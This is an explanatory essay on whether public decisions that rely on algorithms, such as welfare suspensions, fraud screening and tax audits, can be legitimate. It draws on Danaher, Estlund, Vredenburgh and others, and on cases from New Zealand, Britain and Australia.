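# Human reliance on algorithms in public decisions and its legitimacy

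## What is an algorithmic public decision, and what makes one legitimate?

An algorithmic public decision is a rule or judgment that a state body makes with the help of computer programs and can enforce against people. Examples are a court setting bail, a tax agency choosing whom to audit, or a welfare office stopping a payment. Governments have automated parts of this work for decades, mostly to process many cases quickly and cheaply. More recently, many have moved from programs that apply written rules to programs that find statistical patterns in past cases. The newer programs can be hard for anyone to understand, including the officials who use them.

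People cannot opt out of public decisions. Someone whose benefit the state has stopped has no other state to apply to, unlike a customer who dislikes a shop's recommendation software and can buy elsewhere. Political philosophers have long asked what conditions a procedure must meet before a state may rightfully impose its results on people, and they now ask this about procedures that run partly on software.

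### What the algorithm does

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for turning inputs into an output. It can serve several functions in a public decision, and most systems combine them. It can gather and sort data, such as by matching the earnings a claimant declared against payroll records. It can turn the data into a score, such as the estimated probability that a claim contains an error. It can recommend what to do. It can also make the decision without an official looking at the case. *The Threat of Algocracy*, by the philosopher Danaher, mentions one example, a facial-recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences.

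The older way to build such a system is to write its rules by hand. A programmer takes a line from the benefit regulations, such as one requiring the office to refuse a claim if savings exceed a limit, and turns it into code. However long the program is, a person wrote every condition in it, and a clerk with the regulations could work through a case on paper and reach the same answer.

An agency can instead use a model learned from past cases whose outcome it knows, such as claims that investigators found to be fraudulent or sound. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those outcomes. The finished model then scores new cases using a rule that nobody wrote. Sometimes people can still put that rule into words because it comes down to a handful of weighted factors, but sometimes the output depends on too many factors in combination. Danaher, following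 the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, calls a system interpretable if people can reduce its workings to an explanation in ordinary language, and non-interpretable if they cannot.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, blur the contrast. An agency instructs such a model in plain sentences, much like hand-written rules, but how the model applies them depends on what it learned from enormous quantities of text.

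Since June 2026, New Zealand's public injury insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), has used a language model to search medical notes, letters and call transcripts for people whose weekly compensation staff might suspend (Bradley, 2026, *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*). Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps to pick claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review (IBTimes UK, 2026, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the US states that have invested in software to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). The French tax administration uses image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools.

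Agencies tend to stress that software has a limited role in their decisions. ACC says that people make all its decisions, and the British department has promised the same for its reviews. A written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) adds that the department does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. These assurances cover who makes the final decision, but not how much the earlier steps have already determined it.

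### Algocracy and the loop

The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the term *algocracy* for a form of organisation distinct from markets and bureaucracies. Prices structure and limit what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. Danaher applies the term to systems of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. The algorithms do this by collecting and arranging the data officials use to make decisions, and by directing how that data moves through an agency.

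Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term. An algocracy can be good or bad, as a bureaucracy can, and the term does not refer to computers that seize power and rule for their own ends. The types can also overlap. An agency that works under statute can use algorithms in its legal procedures and become partly algocratic while remaining a bureaucracy.

ACC's trial of its tool, which began in October 2025, is a good example because staff still made the decisions. The model sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess". Claims marked "suspend" went to a case manager as high-priority tasks with a 72-hour limit. Case managers who referred a claim to a clinical adviser were told to raise reasons why the person's incapacity might not stem from the covered injury, and were given a pre-written question to send. So the algorithm chose which files staff opened, and the procedure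 around it set the deadline and framed the question. Bradley reported that clinical advisers recommended suspension in about 15 percent of claims selected by staff and 23.5 percent of those selected by the model. These figures are consistent with the model being better at finding claims that no longer qualify, but also with advisers agreeing more readily to suspend a claim that arrives under suspicion.

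The usual terms for how much control people keep come from the debate over armed drones, and Danaher applies them to tax enforcement. With a human *in the loop*, algorithms select taxpayers for audit only when an official asks them to. With a human *on the loop*, the system continuously sorts through incoming data and issues recommendations, or even arrest warrants and court summonses, by itself, but officials decide whether to follow them. With the human *out of the loop*, the system makes all the decisions.

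The drone example separates the terms by what happens when the person does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire without a command, and a weapon with a human on the loop fires unless somebody overrides it. The tax example is looser, since the officials "on" the loop still have to act before a warrant has any effect. The two tests classify ACC's tool differently. Staff are on the loop by the tax example because the tool raises alerts without anyone asking, but they are in the loop by the drone test because payments continue until a member of staff stops them. The drone test is the one that matters to the person receiving the money, and it gives clearer definitions. A human is in the loop if an output has no effect until the human acts, on the loop if it takes effect unless the human steps in, and out of the loop if it takes effect with nobody in a position to stop it.

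A person in the loop or on the loop may still be unable to judge the system's output. An official may have full power to overrule a score from a non-interpretable system but, as Danaher points out, be poorly equipped to second-guess it.

### A welfare office

Suppose a welfare office uses a model, trained on past investigations, to score every claim for fraud risk. If the score is high enough, the model flags the claim, and the office suspends payment unless an officer cancels the flag. The officer can see the claimant's file and the score, but neither she nor the claimant can follow how the model got from one to the other. She is "on the loop", meaning that the suspension takes effect unless she intervenes, even if she is only busy, away or unsure.

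Britain has come close to having this invented office. From 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions used a machine-learning model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, up-front payments for people in urgent need. The department paused flagged claims while officials investigated. It later stopped doing this in response to feedback from politicians and claimants. "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend," the senior civil servant Neil Couling told a committee of MPs, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Officials now pause a claim only if the claimant fails to answer their inquiries.

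The department did not disclose at the time how many claims the model had flagged. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* later reported that over three years the model identified around 7,000 high-risk requests for advances that staff then rejected. This figure covers only some of the flagged claims, and it does not show how many people waited for money they turned out to be entitled to.

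### What legitimacy is

A welfare office can stop a payment whether or not the claimant agrees, so it exercises coercive power. Legitimacy is the property a decision procedure needs to exercise such power rightfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that philosophers disagree about what legitimacy justifies. John Rawls thought it primarily justifies the use of coercion, while Joseph Raz thought it justifies authority, a right to issue directives that people then have a duty to obey. A welfare office needs both justifications because it withholds money and expects claimants to answer its letters.

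On Rawls's view, an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Something similar holds for single decisions. An officer who carefully follows a sound procedure will sometimes stop the wrong person's payment, but the mistake does not by itself show that the office had no right to decide.

Danaher sorts accounts of what makes a procedure legitimate into three groups. On the *instrumental* account, a procedure is more legitimate the better it serves the right aims, whether those are reducing crime, raising well-being or something else. An instrumentalist assessing the welfare office would ask how much fraud the model catches, how many honest claimants lose their payments, and whether officers did better or worse before they had the model. In his theory of authority, Raz similarly argues that the normal way to establish authority over people is to show that they will act better on the reasons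 they already have if they follow the authority's directives than if they try to work from those reasons themselves.

Danaher was unsure whether anyone holds the instrumental account in its pure form, but at least one developed theory comes close. In *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann treats democracy as a secondary value and defends a view that, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is called "liberal instrumentalism".

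The *procedural* account starts from the difficulty of knowing the ideal outcome in advance. The state then needs some other justification for imposing its decision, and proceduralists look for it in virtues the procedure has regardless of the outcome, such as letting the people affected understand what is going on and contribute to the decision. Destri (2020), in *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism*, describes the same split in democratic theory, where instrumentalists value democracy for its outcomes and proceduralists value the process in itself. At the welfare office, a proceduralist would ask whether the claimant learned the grounds of the suspicion and whether she could answer it before the money stopped.

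A *mixed* account counts both procedure and outcomes. Danaher prefers it, mainly because each pure account leads to odd conclusions, and gives the example of a mistreated witness. If a court could reach more accurate verdicts by treating witnesses cruelly, then on a purely outcome-based account the cruelty would seem justified and would make the verdicts more legitimate. If the court instead treated every witness with respect and gave everyone concerned a real part in the proceedings, but its method clearly led to a decision with bad consequences, a purely procedural account would give no grounds for objection. Few people would accept either conclusion.

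An instrumentalist can reply by counting the witness's suffering among the outcomes. Danaher takes this as a sign of how blurred the line between outcome and procedure is, and as a second reason for the mixed account, on which the suffering counts against the court whether it is classed as outcome or procedure. The reply is also weaker than it looks, because once the suffering is one outcome among others, a large enough gain in accuracy will outweigh it and justify the cruelty again.

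The mixed account also has a weakness, since it gives no fixed rule for weighing better results against a worse procedure. In the welfare office, that choice may be hard to avoid. A model could catch more fraud and wrong fewer honest claimants than the officers did, but still be opaque, meaning that claimants cannot follow the grounds for its decisions. This could leave them with nothing definite to contest.

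### Legality and public acceptance

Legitimacy is distinct from legality. ACC suspends payments under section 117 of New Zealand's Accident Compensation Act, and a suspension that meets the terms of that section is lawful. It is a separate question whether the procedure that led to the suspension could rightfully bind the claimant. If a parliament passed a law letting a welfare office stop payments without ever giving a reason, the suspensions would be legal, but a proceduralist would have as much reason to object as before the law passed.

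Legitimacy is also confused with *perceived legitimacy*, the extent to which people regard a decision as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean this kind of belief and traced it to three sources: long tradition, faith in a leader, and trust in the legality of the order. Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy with surveys and experiments, and governments care about it because people obey more steadily when they believe in the order they live under. Some theorists doubt that belief and rightfulness can be fully separated. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which ties legitimacy to what people think without reducing it to their approval.

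Still, acceptance and rightfulness can diverge, and ignorance is one cause. The lawyer and ACC critic Warren Forster told Bradley that thousands of people may not know what part AI played in the suspension of their payments. "Thousands" looks too high for the months since the roll-out. Walton (2026), in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*, reported that the tool had flagged about 2,100 claims, that half of them were unchanged after review, and that some of the rest ended in higher payments. But the worry does not depend on the number. A claimant who does not know that a model selected her file cannot object to it, so her accepting the letter without complaint is very weak evidence that the procedure was rightful.

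## Why might relying on algorithms make public decisions less legitimate?

In 2016, Danaher made one of the best-known arguments that algorithms threaten the legitimacy of public decisions, modelling it on an older argument about rule by experts. The objections to rule by experts apply only partly to software.

### Rule by those who know best

The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know best *epistocracy*. Estlund opposes it, but thinks democrats often oppose it for poor reasons. *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993) sets out the case for it as three claims. The first is that political statements, such as "this benefit rule is unjust", are at least often true or false. The second is that relatively few people know these truths significantly better than everyone else. The third is that their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

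Danaher restates the case in terms of legitimacy. In this version, we ought to judge whether a procedure is legitimate by outcomes that are independent of any procedure, and some group in any society is better placed to know what those outcomes are. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate if that group has sole or predominant authority. The restatement assumes more than the original, because a person can believe that political questions have right answers without believing that reaching those answers gives a state the right to decide.

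Estlund grants that there are political truths, because he thinks anyone who holds that gender discrimination is unjust has already accepted one in the minimal sense the argument needs. He also grants that some people judge political matters better than others, which is hard to deny because nearly everyone thinks that some judge them much worse. He disputes the inference that people with better political judgment are therefore entitled to power.

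Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than a patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to the government they live under, so its authority needs some other basis. Expertise cannot provide one, in Estlund's view, because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. Even if one religion were true and its followers therefore knew best what the state should do, Estlund thinks this would not entitle them to rule, because people outside the religion do not recognise their expertise.

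This rests on a general requirement that nobody may coerce others without a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. The word "qualified" excludes objections that deserve no weight, such as those of someone who thinks their own race has a right to rule. Estlund leaves the full list of exclusions open, so a defender of epistocracy could say that it is unreasonable to distrust experts with a proven record. The requirement would then no longer protect people from the experts' rule.

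Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, gives one argument against epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues that an expert's authority is justified only if it makes up for some failing in the people who obey, such as unreliable judgment, and only if they don't face much the same problem when they adopt a policy of obeying. Someone who judges policies badly may also judge badly which expert to follow. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, defends epistocracy on the ground that incompetence can be a reason to keep people from ruling, though he holds that expertise entitles nobody to rule. In a welfare office, his argument might justify taking decisions away from careless officers, but it would not show who or what should make those decisions instead.

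Estlund thinks accuracy matters as well as fairness. If only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since no one could change the result and so no one would have more influence than anyone else. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right and everyone with a qualified point of view can recognise that they do. Estlund claims that democracy is the most accurate procedure that people could generally accept, though a more accurate one may exist.

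In 1993, Estlund posed the problem of "Who will know the knowers?" This question is easier to answer for some algorithms than for a political elite. There is no agreed test of political wisdom, but a welfare office can compare a fraud model's scores with what investigators later find. Joseph Raz's account of authority requires little more than this. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that, for Raz, people must be able to assess an authority's track record but need not understand its reasoning.

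However, a fraud model's record is incomplete, because the office learns the truth only about claims it investigates. If it investigates mainly the claims that the model flags, it finds out little about the fraud that the model misses. The record also cannot determine how many honest claimants should wait for their money so that the office can catch one dishonest claimant. People could agree on every figure in an audit and still disagree about that, and experts would have no special right to decide it.

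### Danaher's argument

Estlund had in mind a stable group of people with better judgment in general. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, uses a wider notion, in which an arrangement is epistocratic if it favours some decision-makers because they are thought to know better. These decision-makers may know better only about a few decisions, only for a while, or only when their opinions are pooled. An agency that hands work to an algorithm because it expects more accurate answers favours the algorithm for the same sort of reason.

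Danaher distinguishes two worries about such systems. The *hiddenness* concern is that agencies and companies collect and use people's data covertly and without consent. This is a concern about privacy and control over personal information. On such grounds, the European Court of Justice in 2014 struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customers' data for up to two years. The *opacity* concern is that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision, which is a concern about political authority and legitimacy.

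Privacy violations and opaque models can each occur without the other. A welfare office could tell claimants exactly which records it holds, get their consent for each, and then score them with a model that nobody can understand. Another office could secretly buy data on claimants' travel and apply one simple written rule to it. Stronger privacy law would help claimants at the second office but might not help those at the first.

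Danaher's main argument concerns opacity and has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits the scope for active participation and comprehension.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making procedures.

The first premise draws on Estlund's requirement that a procedure be justifiable to people by reasons they can understand. Human experts can also fail this requirement, since they may know more than they can put into words. Danaher thinks algorithms are more likely to fail it, and that this can happen gradually. Agencies adopt systems for their speed and accuracy, and may start with ones that are easy to follow but end up with ones beyond human reasoning.

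Danaher illustrates this with the "chaotic storage" that Amazon uses in some warehouses. Warehouse workers have traditionally put similar things together, with books in one place and furniture in another. In a chaotic system, every item gets a barcode and an algorithm assigns it to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. The method wastes less and moves stock faster, but workers can no longer find anything by themselves and need an algorithm to plot their route to each item. Danaher calls this condition "invisible barbed wire", a phrase borrowed from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov.

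Danaher's warehouse example illustrates dependence better than opacity. The rule for placing goods is simple, but no worker could remember where everything is. Danaher accepts that the system is not completely opaque, since people can follow its purpose. The lack of an explanation also matters far more to a claimant whose payment has stopped than to a worker who finds a novel next to a toaster. The example makes it believable that an organisation could gradually come to rely on software it cannot do without, but the claim about legitimacy depends on the two premises.

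### Do algorithms limit comprehension and participation?

Danaher gives three reasons agencies will struggle to keep their systems understandable. Some systems stay confidential because of trade secrecy and the fear that people will game them. Machine learning produces rules that no programmer chose. New programs are usually built on older ones, so an output may depend on interactions among many programs.

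Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, replies that the problem may be overestimated. Many systems use simpler models such as decision trees, which reach an output through a series of questions that a person can follow, and there are promising methods for explaining individual outputs of complex models. Binns and Danaher both accept that interpretability can reduce accuracy. Danaher's second premise is therefore true of some systems but not others. For example, a program that applies a written savings limit need not make a decision harder to understand than the regulation itself.

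It also matters what the algorithm replaces. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (Chomanski, 2022) cites Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer's review of research on judges. In one study of bail decisions, judges mentioned a complex set of factors and always said they had considered the defendant's ties to the community, but an analysis of their decisions found that they had followed the prosecutors' recommendations. If human decision-makers often cannot give their real reasons, replacing them with an opaque algorithm takes away less than it seems to.

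A judge's stated reason may not be what moved the judge, which is a serious point against idealising human judgment. But the stated reason still has some value, because it gives a defendant ways to challenge the decision that a bare risk score does not. A defendant who hears that her ties to the community are weak can bring evidence that they are strong, and a higher court can ask whether the stated reason supports the decision.

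Danaher pairs participation with comprehension, but people can have either without the other. A claimant may understand a savings limit but have no say in how the office applies it to her, and citizens can help decide whether an office may use a model that few of them understand. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, favour this kind of collective participation. They compare it to insurance, where legislatures and regulators set capital requirements and ban discrimination but leave individual premiums to the insurers. Similarly, elected bodies could set limits for automated systems and leave technical choices to experts. This would give citizens influence over the rules, but a claimant who wants to contest the judgment in her own case would still need a hearing.

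### Are the programmers the real rulers?

One might doubt that the algorithm itself threatens legitimacy, because people design every system. Politicians specify an aim, such as reducing fraud, and programmers decide how the software will pursue it. Everyone else may be deferring to these politicians and programmers rather than to the algorithm.

Danaher gives two replies to the objection that programmers are the ones who really rule. First, some systems may exceed even their makers' understanding, so deferring to the system is not the same as deferring to its makers' judgment. Second, if programmers do rule, the threat of algocracy (rule by algorithm) becomes one of epistocracy (rule by those with superior knowledge), which is no improvement. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, finds a related difficulty in trying to fix the problem with explanations. The two prominent approaches, opening systems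 to inspection and telling people what would have changed their result, are meant to empower individuals, but Pamuk argues that both create problematic relationships of dependence.

The doubt about programmers deserves more weight than Danaher gives it, because designers make political choices as well as technical ones. Any tool that predicts reoffending has to balance detaining people who would not have committed crimes against releasing people who go on to commit them. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that reasonable people disagree about the right balance. They argue that when courts began to use COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, its maker Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. No legislature had to approve that transfer, and it would need a justification even if Northpointe had published all its code.

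### Can better results outweigh opacity?

Danaher holds a mixed account of legitimacy and repeatedly weighs the opacity of algorithms against their benefits. His first premise, however, makes participation and comprehension sound like strict requirements. If they were, a procedure without them would have no legitimacy, and no gain in accuracy could make up for the loss.

Chomanski offers a premise that fits this better. When people cannot understand a decision or take part in it in an informed way, that is a *prima facie* reason to think the decision less legitimate, which means other reasons can outweigh it. On this version, legitimacy comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to justify doing so but is not automatically wrong to use it.

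Under the weaker premise, it is no longer enough for a critic of the welfare office to point out that nobody can follow the fraud model. But the office has to show that the model works well enough to justify what claimants lose, and that a model they could follow would not provide most of the same gain. Chomanski's premise does not include this second condition, but it is hard to see how an office could justify opacity it did not need.

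Chomanski also suggests that citizens may have little to lose. Most voters know very little about how their government makes decisions, with or without algorithms, and it is rational for them not to spend time finding out, since a single vote rarely changes anything. He concludes that we should look at whether algorithms improve social outcomes. His argument is more convincing for the general public than for the people a decision affects. Someone who has just lost her income has a strong incentive to find out why, and she does lose something if she no longer can. Chomanski himself observes that the people most affected may be the least able to afford the skills they would need to understand the system.

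### Whose duties does opacity violate?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, agrees that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because opaque government leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers seem not to be bound by such obligations and rights in the relevant sense. The standards philosophers use to judge human rulers would therefore apply less strongly to algorithms, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate would need new grounds.

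For example, if a minister closes a hospital and refuses to explain why, she wrongs the people she owes an explanation. A computer program, like a thermostat, owes nobody an explanation, so it cannot wrong anyone by failing to give one.

This may be a good objection to some criticisms of a state run entirely by algorithms. It does much less to excuse a welfare office, which still has its own duties after it installs a fraud model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes public officials as agents of the public who exercise delegated authority within mandates set by law. Officials control how a system operates, while the public typically sees only its outputs. If the law entitles a claimant to reasons and an appeal, and the office uses a model that leaves it unable to provide them, the office has violated her rights, even though the model itself has no duties.

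Volkov's account of why opacity matters even supports the critic, because it identifies a specific wrong. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains how this wrong arises: people who cannot understand how an algorithm works cannot meaningfully contest decisions based on it or obtain redress. A state cannot avoid this criticism by removing officials from the decision process, because a public body still chose to install the system and can remove it. Volkov's exemption would apply only if no person or institution remained answerable for what the algorithm did.

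On the same account, opacity may do little harm in some cases. The French tax administration's pool-spotting software could be as hard to interpret as any image-recognition model, but the reason for the tax is the pool, which anyone can see, so a homeowner can answer the software's finding by showing that there is no pool. New Zealand's claim-sorting tool is a harder case. A claimant can dispute the medical grounds that a clinical adviser gives for suspending her payments, but not the model's grounds for picking out her file. Whether that wrongs her depends on whether people have a right not to face extra scrutiny without a reason, which Volkov's principle alone cannot settle.

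### What critics mean by "legitimacy"

Stone and Mittelstadt think much of the writing on automated decisions has lost sight of what legitimacy is. Some authors treat it as a matter of public belief, although the public was wrong about Enron and Volkswagen before their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the public is especially likely to make such mistakes about automated systems, because people stop questioning institutions that are part of their daily lives and because software looks objective.

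In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) explicitly uses "legitimacy" in this sociological sense. Abiri argues that opacity undermines legitimacy because people who cannot get understandable reasons cannot come to believe that power is rightful. Where agencies cannot explain each decision, Abiri recommends substitutes such as published principles, short letters giving reasons in plain language, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These proposals are sensible, but the argument for them concerns perceived legitimacy, and a reassuring letter that misdescribed how the model worked might produce the same belief as an accurate one.

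Stone and Mittelstadt argue that other authors confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise. These qualities concern how someone uses power or for what ends, while legitimacy concerns who is entitled to hold it. In their example, a person who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does is still not entitled to run the friend's finances. This is much the same point as Estlund's question about the boss.

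Applied strictly, this criticism applies to Danaher too. Stone and Mittelstadt count transparency and the chance to contest a decision among the conditions on *how* power is used, so an opaque procedure might be a bad use of power that the office is entitled to hold. Their division is disputable, since on Raz's account the right to rule depends on results. Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that a condition on how power is used can affect legitimacy when it limits the power itself. For example, if a statute lets an office stop payments only for stated reasons, an office that stops them without stating any is using a power the statute doesn't give it.

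### Why not simply resist?

Morozov urges people to make a political issue of these systems and to sabotage them. Danaher doubts this would work, because the technologies that supply the data are everywhere and people depend on them so much that they no longer notice them. But the main objection to resistance is that algorithms can improve public decisions.

Danaher's chief example is tax collection. Tax evasion takes money from public services, and revenue agencies are often short of staff. Officials may miss connections between separate pools of financial data that an algorithm can search without tiring. Danaher also cites research, associated with the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which statistical methods predicted better than human experts in certain fields. Such gains might support what the political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls *output legitimacy*, which a government earns by solving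 its people's common problems, as distinct from *input legitimacy*, which it earns by reflecting what they want.

Automation may also make procedures fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that it can protect minorities by limiting the role of human intuition. Police or border officers who choose whom to search may be biased without knowing it, and a properly built system need not be. Zarsky also suggests that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who could count on human officials to favour them.

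Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into the steps they write. Learned models can also pick up bias from their training data. If officers have mostly investigated claimants from one neighbourhood, most of the fraud on record will come from there, and a model trained on that record may send investigators back. Still, an agency can test a model for unequal treatment by running thousands of cases through it, which it cannot easily do with an officer's intuition. Zarsky's suggestion about the majority's motives is speculation. Even if it were true, it would not answer the opacity argument, because members of a minority also need to know why the state has singled them out.

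Danaher concludes that blocking and dismantling algorithmic systems across government would sacrifice too much. This is a good argument against general resistance, but it doesn't rule out refusing particular systems. Stone and Mittelstadt think abolishing a system will often be more appropriate than trying to make it legitimate. An agency can also keep a model and give up one use of it, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did when it stopped automatically pausing claims its model had flagged.

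Danaher instead looks for ways to keep the systems while keeping people involved, and considers four:

- a legal requirement that people review what algorithms decide;
- drugs or implants that improve people's ability to understand and reason;
- *sousveillance*, in which citizens use their own recording devices to watch the authorities;
- partnerships between individuals and algorithms of their own, either as separate assistants or as technology built into the body.

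Danaher doubts that any of these solutions would be enough alone and thinks the most viable approach may be to combine review with enhancement. The law would let the state use only systems that capable people can review, and enhancement would enable enough citizens to review them that the reviewers would not become a new ruling elite.

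## How much must citizens understand of the decisions that bind them?

Danaher's first premise makes comprehension a condition of legitimacy, but people can understand a decision more or less well. One taxpayer might know only that the tax agency's software picks out likely evaders. Another might know which facts about her finances raised her score, and a third might even be able to repeat the calculation. Danaher thinks knowing the software's general purpose is not enough. He argues that because citizens are moral equals, a state that coerces them must let them examine and challenge the factors its system relies on, not just assure them that the system tends to get good results. He adds that they do not need to understand the system in extremely fine detail.

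The range between those limits is wide. The right level of understanding depends on what people need it for and how hard it is for them to get.

### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, the information scholar Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. A company or agency may keep an algorithm secret on purpose. People may lack the technical skill to read code. And a model may have learned to sort cases in a way that even specialists cannot follow.

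These sources need different remedies. A parliament can end secrecy by making agencies publish their code, or reduce the harm by sending in auditors who keep what they see confidential. People who lack technical skill can learn it or rely on an adviser who has it. Neither publication nor education will make a complex learned model understandable. A welfare office could publish every number in its fraud model and teach every claimant statistics, and the claimants might still not see why the model flagged one claim and passed another. To explain those results, the office would have to switch to a simpler model, such as a short list of weighted factors, or settle for an approximate account of the one it has. In a passage that DataEthics.eu quotes, Burrell expects no single tool to solve the problem and thinks the right mix of audits, regulation, open alternatives and education will depend on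 how the algorithm is used.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, also counts complexity itself as a source of opacity. Even if each part of a system is public and readable, there may be too many parts for one person to understand the whole. The welfare office's procedure, for example, includes the fraud model, the software that matches payroll records, the score at which the office suspends payment, and the instructions to officers. An agency can at least keep a record of what each part does and who decided on it.

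### The cost of understanding

A government might say that citizens can understand its algorithms because it publishes them and anyone is free to learn to read them. Chomanski tests this claim with an imaginary case called *Consultation*. Springfield's city charter requires the council to consult the public before making a binding decision. The council advertises a meeting widely and lets anyone attend, but holds it in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. It then changes the law and says it has followed the charter.

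Part of the trouble is that rich residents can afford the flight more easily than poor ones. If Springfield's meeting were about poverty relief, hardly anyone receiving that relief would attend. Chomanski thinks the arrangement would be wrong even if everyone had the same income, unless they could all easily afford to fly. A government needs a powerful reason to make participation expensive, such as the meeting being unsafe anywhere else. Learning how an algorithm works also takes time and money, so a government cannot call its system comprehensible merely because people could understand it after long and expensive study. Its claim to legitimacy weakens as the time and money required increase and as the decisions become more serious.

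The helicopter example is a good argument against purely formal openness. But every passenger needs a seat, whereas one adviser who has learned how a fraud model works can explain it to hundreds of claimants. The effort each citizen needs to understand a decision therefore depends heavily on the help available.

Few citizens may try to understand the decisions that bind them, even when doing so takes little effort. Political scientists use the term *rational ignorance* for voters' sensible choice not to study policies they can hardly influence. Chomanski gives the example of some local authorities that tried to draw residents into city planning by giving them digital mapping tools, but participation did not rise. Krek, who studied such schemes, explained that most citizens had little to gain from taking part in planning and would have needed a lot of effort to learn the software. People who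 never expect to deal with a bail court or a child-protection agency have just as little reason to study the algorithms used there.

Rational ignorance is a serious problem for the view that a decision is legitimate only if citizens actually understand it. Voters seldom understand how human officials decide, so hardly any government's decisions would be legitimate, with or without algorithms. It is less of a problem if legitimacy requires only that citizens *could* understand the decision with reasonable effort. Few residents read their city's accounts, but publishing them still restrains the treasurer, because a journalist or a political rival might read them.

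Chomanski also considers teaching only the affected communities about the algorithms. In some models of voting this would be enough, because uninformed votes split at random and the informed minority decides the result. But opinions about people on benefits are unlikely to split at random, so an informed minority of claimants could easily be outvoted.

### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what people need to do with an explanation. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C., used a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and fired some of them based on its scores. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify a measure it could not explain.

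In Vredenburgh's terms, the teachers lacked *informed self-advocacy*, the abilities to speak up for one's interests when officials make rules, to plan one's conduct to meet the rules, and to hold officials to account for mistakes and unfairness. She argues that an institution with authority over people who cannot realistically leave it is legitimate and fair only if they have these abilities. On her account, explanation is a right because it protects an important and widespread interest better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden.

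Bare evidence is one such alternative, but Vredenburgh thinks it is usually too weak. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. This led to a discrimination complaint only because his father, a retired lawyer, saw what the score might mean. Most applicants would have needed to know why the employer used the test before they could tell whether they had grounds for complaint.

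The cost condition is harder to meet. An explanation simple enough for a claimant to use may misdescribe a complicated model, an accurate one may be useful only to experts, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that officials explain the rules and the reasons for them in general terms, and that the state provide free experts to interpret the explanation and argue on people's behalf. Caseworkers once did this job in Indiana. After the state piloted automated eligibility checks, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign.

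Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is good evidence that a high-level account can be enough. An automated system sent debt notices to thousands of people on benefits after spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Many had seasonal or irregular work, so the system credited them with earnings in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how the system had handled their own file. But Robodebt applied one simple rule, and a learned model may not have one to publicise. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation will sometimes forbid an opaque procedure, when the stakes are high, the procedure imposes harms or withholds entitlements, and people have no chance to understand how to comply. A model that suspends welfare payments could well meet those conditions.

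Lazar argues for a duty of explanation on different grounds. He holds that those who govern must pursue good aims, follow proper procedures and have authority from the people, and that they cannot meet the last two conditions if nobody is able to check. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish has no way to prove the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. He therefore proposes a *publicity requirement*, under which a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that power is being used legitimately and by those with the right to use it.

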